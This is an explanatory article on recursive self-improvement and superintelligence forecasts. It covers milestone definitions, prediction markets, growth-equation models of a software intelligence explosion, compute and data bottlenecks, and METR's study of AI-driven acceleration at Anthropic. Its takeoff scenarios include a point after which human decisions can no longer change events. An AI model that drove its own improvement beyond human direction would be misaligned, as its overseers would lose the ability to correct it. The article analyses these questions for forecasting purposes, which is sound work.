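# From self-improving AI to superintelligence: timeline estimates and what prediction markets add

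## What is being forecast, and what is a prediction market?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Some forecasters expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, within a few years. Others expect the process to take decades or to stall. Researchers estimate dates using mathematical models and surveys. Traders on prediction markets also make forecasts, by buying and selling contracts that pay out if a stated event happens by a stated date.

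In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which our existing models of the world stop working. He took the word from a remark of John von Neumann's about accelerating technology. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based those dates largely on the steady growth of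 computer hardware, whereas present forecasts rely more on measurements of what AI systems can do.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement usually means that one AI system designs and creates a better one, which creates a better one still, and so on (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). This definition doesn't specify how much of the work people still do, and much of the public argument comes from different answers to that question.

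In the mildest sense of self-improvement, AI assists human researchers by writing code, generating training data or helping to analyse results. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes for himself, calls this "weak recursion" and considers it the historical norm. Smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and AI has been used in AI research for years.

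In a more demanding sense, AI does whole research tasks. A person sets the goal, and the system plans the experiments, runs them and decides what to try next. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a small case from 2026, in which a system named A-Evolve-Training was assigned to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques, used the results to adjust later experiments, and modestly raised the model's benchmark scores, but people had chosen the assignment. Ball makes the same point about much larger efforts at the AI companies. He suspects that when AI speeds up work on well-specified tasks, it was very often a human researcher who specified them.

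Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI develops its successor on its own. Ball calls this "strong recursion" and sees almost no evidence that it has begun. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for something slightly looser, in which AI does most of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing improvements with limited human direction. On this account, the thing that improves itself can be a system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than one program rewriting its own code, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The fact that AI does a growing share of the work does not show that this condition holds.

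Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He argued that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. His objection applies to full RSI but not to the milder senses of the term, and he noted that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades.

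Engineers also use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for something much narrower. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that papers on software agents now apply the term to loops that improve a system's prompts, tools or stored memory while the underlying model stays frozen. A headline about RSI may therefore refer only to better prompts. The newsletter thezvi points out that the full version will have no exact starting point, but still calls it useful to speak of a time when RSI has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner.

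### The milestones

Forecasters used to ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive. The term is too vague to put a date on. In a 2023 survey cited in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI academics gave a median estimate of 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task. Their estimate for when all human occupations would become fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions sound nearly alike.

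The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, in April 2025. It has mostly replaced the term "AGI" with narrower milestones, each with a test for whether it has been reached.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | The project's test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding in an AI company's research | With no human coders left, the company's work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
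| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of the research, including the choice of experiments | The company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all intellectual work, at least as well as top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States |
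| Superintelligence (ASI) | Nearly all intellectual tasks, far better than the best people | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

The main difference between an automated coder and a SAR is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting the results. An automated coder builds any experiment quickly, but people must still tell it which ones to build.

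The automated coder and the SAR concern work inside an AI company. TED-AI and superintelligence concern intellectual work in general, and the project acknowledges that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly. Their dates are less certain for that reason, as well as because they are further off. None of the four milestones requires a robot that can do manual work such as plumbing. People who worry about the consequences may have other endpoints in mind. For example, thezvi lists the first large effect on the physical world and the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events.

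### Timeline and takeoff

The time until superintelligence consists of the wait for a first milestone, such as the automated coder or the SAR, and the takeoff, the period between that milestone and superintelligence.

Published dates often cover only the time until AI research is automated. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, states that its model covers the time to an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) but leaves out the takeoff from there to superintelligence. The 2032 date is therefore not a forecast for superintelligence.

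Forecasters disagree widely about how long the skipped stage would last. Takeoff could be short if each improvement makes the next one quicker to find, or long if good ideas run out faster than the AI improves. Simulations with the AI Futures Project's model range from a takeoff of months to a fizzle, in which superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. People who agree on when AI will take over coding can therefore still disagree by a decade or more about when superintelligence will arrive.

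The length of a takeoff also depends on where the count begins. Lifland's percentages start from the automated coder, while METR's note starts the takeoff at the SAR, which by definition can do everything an automated coder can and more. The same expected course of events therefore gives a shorter takeoff on METR's count.

### Reading a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over a range of dates, and forecasters call this distribution a timeline. In December 2025, Lifland's timeline gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 (the 10th percentile), a 50% chance by mid-2032 (the median) and a 90% chance by 2085 (the 90th percentile). The 10th percentile is five years before the median, while the 90th is more than fifty years after it. Reporting only the median, as newspapers would, leaves out most of this information.

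Many forecasters also report quartiles, the dates by which they give the event a 25% and a 75% chance of happening. Half of their probability lies between those two dates, so the gap is a quick measure of how unsure they are.

The median also differs from the mode, the single most likely date. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes before the median. This difference caused confusion over *AI 2027*. In the discussion thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's writers explained that its pace was faster than the writers' medians but close to most of their modes. At publication, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an earlier and stricter version of the automated coder, was 2030.

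Adding the median length of takeoff to the median date of the automated coder gives only a rough date for superintelligence, because both distributions are skewed and the two may be correlated. In the project's model, an early automated coder tends to go with a fast takeoff. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo is unsure that this is right, because if the automated coder comes late, far more computing power will have accumulated by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

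Some forecasts are conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a SAR would likely arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Someone who thinks governments or companies may well slow things down should give a lower probability that it will actually happen by then. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a given date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. A market contract normally has no such condition, so its price corresponds to the overall chance of 50%.

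Forecasts also become outdated, so a predicted date is close to useless here unless the reader knows when it was made. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, his median for the SAR, a harder milestone, moved from about 2030 to 2027, chiefly because of a new METR study of how fast Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its models.

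### One trade in an event contract

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens by a stated date. Suppose the event is an AI system passing a named test before 1 January 2030. A buyer who thinks this fairly likely pays 20 cents. A seller who thinks it unlikely puts up the other 80 cents, and the exchange holds the dollar. If a system passes in time, the buyer gets the dollar, a gain of 80 cents; otherwise the seller gets it, a gain of 20 cents.

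If the true chance of the event is p, the buyer's average gain in cents is 80p − 20(1 − p), or 100p − 20, which is zero when p is 20%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher than 20% has a reason to buy at that price, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell. Their trades push the price towards a level where the two sides balance, which is why people read a price of 20 cents as a probability of 20%. In practice, buyers offer a little less than sellers ask, so readers use the midpoint. The price also needs correcting for fees and for the cost of leaving money idle for years.

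The buyer can sell the contract before 2030. If good news raises the price to 35 cents, she can sell at a 15-cent profit. Prices can therefore respond to news long before the event.

A contract with one deadline gives only the chance that the event happens by that date. Sketching the whole distribution of possible dates takes several contracts on the same event with different deadlines.

The outcome of a prediction market contract depends on its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who wins. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, describes weekly contracts on which company has the best AI model. These contracts use a ranking by Arena, a site that relies on users' votes instead of objective scores on tasks, so traders are betting on which company's model is most popular. Superintelligence is harder to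 define, and a contract on it needs a test that a stranger could apply. The price is then a forecast of the result of that test, even if the contract's title suggests something else.

### Four kinds of crowd forecast

The case for taking prediction market prices seriously goes back at least to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that markets gather scattered knowledge better than any central planner can. But press reports often use the term "prediction market" for four different things, only two of which are markets.

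Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade event contracts for real money. Together they handle billions of dollars a month, but little of that trading is about AI. An essay in Asterisk found that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. It found only a few dozen markets on AI, with about $25 million traded on which lab would have the top model on a given date.

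Manifold works similarly, but people trade with play money, so a trader who bets wrong loses only points and standing. Users can also write their own questions, which the real-money exchanges did not allow when the essay appeared. This lets them open markets on distant or unusually specific milestones that an exchange might never list, but how well a question is worded depends on the user who wrote it.

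Metaculus is a forecasting platform without trading. Participants enter their own probabilities, and the site combines them into one figure. They don't have to find a seller or tie up money until a date such as 2040. For "when will" questions, they can enter a distribution over dates, so the site can report a median and quartiles, whereas an exchange would need several contracts to do this. However, the combined figure is an average of opinions, and no one can make money by correcting it.

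In an expert panel or survey, the organisers choose whom to ask. One example is the 2023 survey of AI academics. Its respondents knew the field, but the AI Futures Project doubts that most experts have thought much about forecasting AGI. It also points out that the survey's answers changed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone by a fixed year or the year by which it would reach a fixed probability. A survey's median also doesn't change after the responses are collected, while a price on Kalshi can change within hours.

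## Why might AI that builds AI reach superintelligence quickly?

Even if AI took over all of AI research, progress could still slow down, either because each improvement makes the next one much harder to find or because something other than research effort runs short. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* against Good, who went straight from a machine that can design better machines to an intelligence explosion. They call AI progress that keeps speeding up without any more people or chips "self-sustaining acceleration". By their rough calculation, the loop in which AI improves AI is still too weak for that, though it is getting stronger.

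### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with a better model, because a company can put many copies of it to work on research at the same time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their estimate starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day. It divides that by about 500,000 tokens, the amount models used in one set of AI research tasks on runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day.

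This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than current models. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that serves customers. But a company that could spare only a hundredth of that capacity would still have about 200,000 extra researchers.

These researchers then look for better software, which here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and code. For example, Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve discovered algorithmic changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

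Better software then reduces the computing power needed to run and train models, so a company can run more copies of a model or train a more capable one on the same chips. The larger or more capable AI workforce then works on the next round of improvements. Efficiency gains have been large even with people doing most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

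Iron and railways also fed their own growth, but they didn't cause explosive growth. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ because of how much of the research it does itself. When people do most of the research, a better tool speeds up only a small part of it, but as AI takes over more tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger part.

### Software and hardware

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

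These loops run at very different speeds. A company can run a better algorithm on its existing chips almost at once, but making a better chip requires building or refitting a factory, which takes years. Forecasts of a takeoff lasting a year or less therefore usually rely on the software loop alone and assume a roughly fixed stock of chips.

The slower loops matter most if the software loop stalls. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that improvements in chips could still set off an intelligence explosion, which might start more gradually and later become very fast. A stall in software would therefore delay superintelligence but not rule it out.

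### The growth equation

Most work on the software loop uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s for economic growth. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of each unit of computing power, and let E be research input, the amount of research that people or AI systems are doing. Then:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the starting pace, and the exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research input helps. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. Duplicated work and steps that have to wait for others are reasons to expect a smaller gain. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the pace by only 41%.

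The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency slows a given research team's progress by 29%.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, E grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

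Researchers usually express the returns to software research as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the input doubles efficiency twice, so the same hardware can run four times as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, doubling the input raises efficiency by only 41%, too little to support the next doubling. At the threshold, r = 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

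### Ten doublings

An example with invented numbers shows how much the pace of progress depends on r. Suppose AI has just taken over all the research, the first doubling of software efficiency takes two months, and β is 0.5. The table gives the total time for ten, twenty and thirty doublings.

| λ | r | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 15 months | 22 months | 26 months |
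| 0.5 | 1.0 | 20 months | 40 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 28 months | 84 months | 195 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so the company can run about a thousand times as many AI researchers. If λ is 0.6, the larger workforce would by itself make progress 64 times as fast. But ideas have also become 32 times harder to find, so progress is twice as fast as at the start. If λ is 0.4, the larger workforce would by itself make progress only 16 times as fast, so progress is half as fast as at the start.

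The effect compounds because each doubling in the top row takes 7% less time than the one before it, while each doubling in the bottom row takes 7% more. After ten doublings, the slow case has taken almost twice as long as the fast one. After thirty, the slow case has taken sixteen years and the fast one a little over two.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If β were 1 and λ were 1.2, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 13% less time than the last instead of 7% less.

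The times in the table also scale with the length of the first doubling, which is uncertain. Chan and colleagues use recent estimates that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, while the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 implies a doubling about every nine months. If the first doubling takes that long, the 15 months in the top row become roughly 34 and 66 months, respectively. But millions of AI researchers should shorten the first doubling, perhaps by a lot.

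It is also unclear which column applies, because superintelligence is a level of ability, while A measures efficiency. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that in most models of the explosion, AI becomes more numerous, whereas most people imagine it getting smarter. They add that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Ten doublings of efficiency may be plenty if each brings a large gain in ability, but even thirty may be too few if the gains are small.

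### Estimates of r and of the speed of takeoff

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), that survey found that returns could be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied from field to field.

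Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a proxy for research input. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields include 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

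Counting papers on language models misses a good deal of the research behind them, such as techniques that came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates they give imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this method ignores research outside the company. If that research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as they think likely, the true r is higher.

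The estimates could be too high or too low for other reasons. All the data come from years when computing power grew very fast. Some software advances, such as the transformer (the design behind present language models), bring large gains only with a lot of computing power, so r could be lower on fixed hardware than it was in the past. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including those would raise r.

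To estimate the speed of progress from r, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures across the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

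The tenfold speed-up depends on a λ of 1.40, which many economists would find odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, although duplicated work and waiting would suggest that the pace less than doubles. Whitfill and Wu's own model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. This is only a rough check, because λ and β were estimated together and capping λ would change β.

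Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has produced the best-known estimates of how large a software explosion would be. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that one is plausible. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates many possible takeoffs. Each run draws values for the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, for r, and for the limit on how far software can improve. The range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

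Davidson and Houlden guessed overall that there was a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. "Years of progress" means progress at recent rates, from software and hardware together. Since the range for r extends well above and below 1, the simulations include fizzles as well as explosions, and the percentages largely reflect Davidson and Houlden's judgement about the inputs.

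### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that research productivity had fallen in agriculture, medicine and computer chips. Doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI research may follow the same pattern.

Ideas in AI research probably do get harder to find, but the growth equation already allows for this with a β above zero, and r can still be above 1. Chips kept improving for decades because the number of people working on them kept rising. In an automated software loop, the research workforce would grow without any hiring, since each gain in efficiency lets the company run more AI researchers. The estimates of r are the best available evidence on whether it would grow fast enough, and Bloom and his colleagues' work is a good reason not to assume that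 it would.

### Experiments need computing power

Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it, and in AI that usually means training a model. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of automated researchers may have far more ideas than they can test. This is the most serious objection to a software explosion, and the evidence on it is poor.

The speed depends a lot on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, computing power and researchers are substitutes. A company with many researchers and few chips can design its experiments more carefully, run only the most promising ones and keep making progress. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and adding researchers helps less and less until research reaches a limit set by the supply of chips.

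According to Whitfill and Wu, the condition for an explosion with substitutes is still r above 1. With complements, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any AI.

They then estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. The estimate was 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes.

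However, a given amount of computing power allows fewer useful experiments as models grow, at least if results from small models don't carry over to large ones. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient training doesn't help in this version either, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and for the largest models in the same proportion.

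Both estimates are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which the second version needs to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently, and that value implies complements rather than substitutes.

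If σ is exactly 1, between the two versions, computing power slows the loop without capping it. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input at the leading companies, so a growing AI workforce would expand only the remaining third. Their estimates of r would then have to be divided by about three, which lowers them from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, below the threshold.

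Takeoff could still be fast if compute and research labor are complements, because the limit on the speedup could be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson gives an example with moderate complementarity (a σ of about 0.83). An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year of progress would take about 12 days.

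There is also some evidence against a strong bottleneck, because the ratio of computing power to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either halting progress. This is better evidence against a bottleneck in raw computing power than against one in large experiments, which have become more expensive as models have grown.

The dispute is largely about whether small experiments predict what works at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI researchers might find ways to do it better. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. The hardest part would be checking the results on the largest models, which only a few companies can afford.

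### The slowest task

Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of research work instantaneous, while the last tenth takes people as long as before. Research then runs ten times as fast, and it can't go any faster until the human part shrinks. If that part falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times the original speed. How quickly research accelerates therefore depends largely on how quickly the human part shrinks as AI improves.

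*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this question by separating two effects of better technology. AI does more research per unit of computing power, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The tasks are complements, so more efficient AI can't make up for a task that AI can't do, and only the second effect removes that bottleneck. This is a problem for the simple growth equation, which treats a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the research workforce. The model doesn't settle the compute dispute, because it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

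Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can produce an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. That result is theoretical, and nobody has good data on which tasks will resist or for how long, though research taste is an obvious candidate.

Training data could be a similar bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly overcome this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. The same method suits AI research, since an AI can change a training procedure and see whether the result improves. In biology, the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

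An intelligence explosion could therefore be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI systems, from the "broad" ones that matter for the rest of the economy, and say that narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. An AI that was far better than any human at improving AI would not yet be a superintelligence.

### Long training runs

Large training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new three-month run, there could be only four generations of models a year, no matter how quickly the AI researchers worked. In the fastest case of the ten-doublings example, a doubling takes only about a month by the end, so runs of that length would slow progress.

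Companies can reduce the delay from long training runs in two ways. They can keep improving an existing model after its main training, as they already do. They can also use gains in training efficiency to shorten the runs, since doubling efficiency halves the time needed to reach the same level of ability. But gains used to shorten runs can't also make the next model more capable. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow an intelligence explosion. Training time seems more likely to lengthen a takeoff of months than to prevent it, unless post-training improvements run out early.

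### Physical limits

No software can become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1, which would end a software explosion. What matters is how much AI would improve before then.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that each of the three loops could raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That is about 66 to 100 doublings, far more than the table above shows. If they are right, physical limits would not prevent a fast takeoff.

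Such figures rest on thin evidence, however. For the paper with Houlden, Davidson interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and asked them to guess the size of the gains. He calls the resulting estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations. He takes this as a reason to put more probability on very dramatic explosions, but it should also raise the probability of one that ends early.

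Time also limits progress, and may do so well before efficiency does. In the top row of the table, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 30 months, which is impossible. Ho and Whitfill attribute this to the growth equation, which puts no hard limit on how much research can happen at once. Even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software explosion, research input would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and no one has been able to test the equation under those conditions.

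## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. METR reached these conclusions after studying the company for eleven weeks and published them on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report is the best evidence so far on how strong the feedback loop is in practice, but the margin of error is wide, and Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication.

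### What METR could examine

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed around fifteen employees. They also had data that outsiders almost never see. METR's list, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR didn't test the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

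Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose which ones relied on redacted material, but it concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

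Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR took no payment for the study, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. However, according to thezvi, METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration before getting this result.

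### The capabilities index

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access.

Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year.

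The unreleased models matter a lot to METR's estimate. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from spring 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed. METR could add three newer, unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their scores make a lasting change more plausible. They also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic reported in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Haiku 5.5, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto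 freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include or how to build the index. Any such index needs an assumption about how much harder some tasks are than others, and the measured gap between two strong models depends on that assumption. When METR varied it, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

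The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the study's main limitations. METR offers two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its improvement since then look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison.

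Even if we ignore the other companies, a low starting point is a problem because a company that is catching up can double its pace without any help from AI. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Another limitation is that the AECI measures tasks with answers that are easy to check. Companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do open-ended work. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that overfitting to benchmarks could have inflated the result. The result could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

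METR's overall judgement draws on the redacted evidence as well as the index. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence alone makes some acceleration likely but doesn't establish how much.

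### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Forecasters need to separate total acceleration from AI-attributable acceleration, which is how many times faster progress is because AI helps with the research. Only AI-attributable acceleration can reinforce itself, because faster research can produce better AI that speeds up research further.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic uses more computing power to train its models every year, but it already did so before October 2025. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted so long.

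METR's subjective best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so AI's contribution must have grown during the year for the 80% to be right.

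Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Human researchers developed that technique. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period, so they don't explain a break a year later. But another human discovery could have had a similar effect.

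If the total pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total, that factor would be about 1.24.

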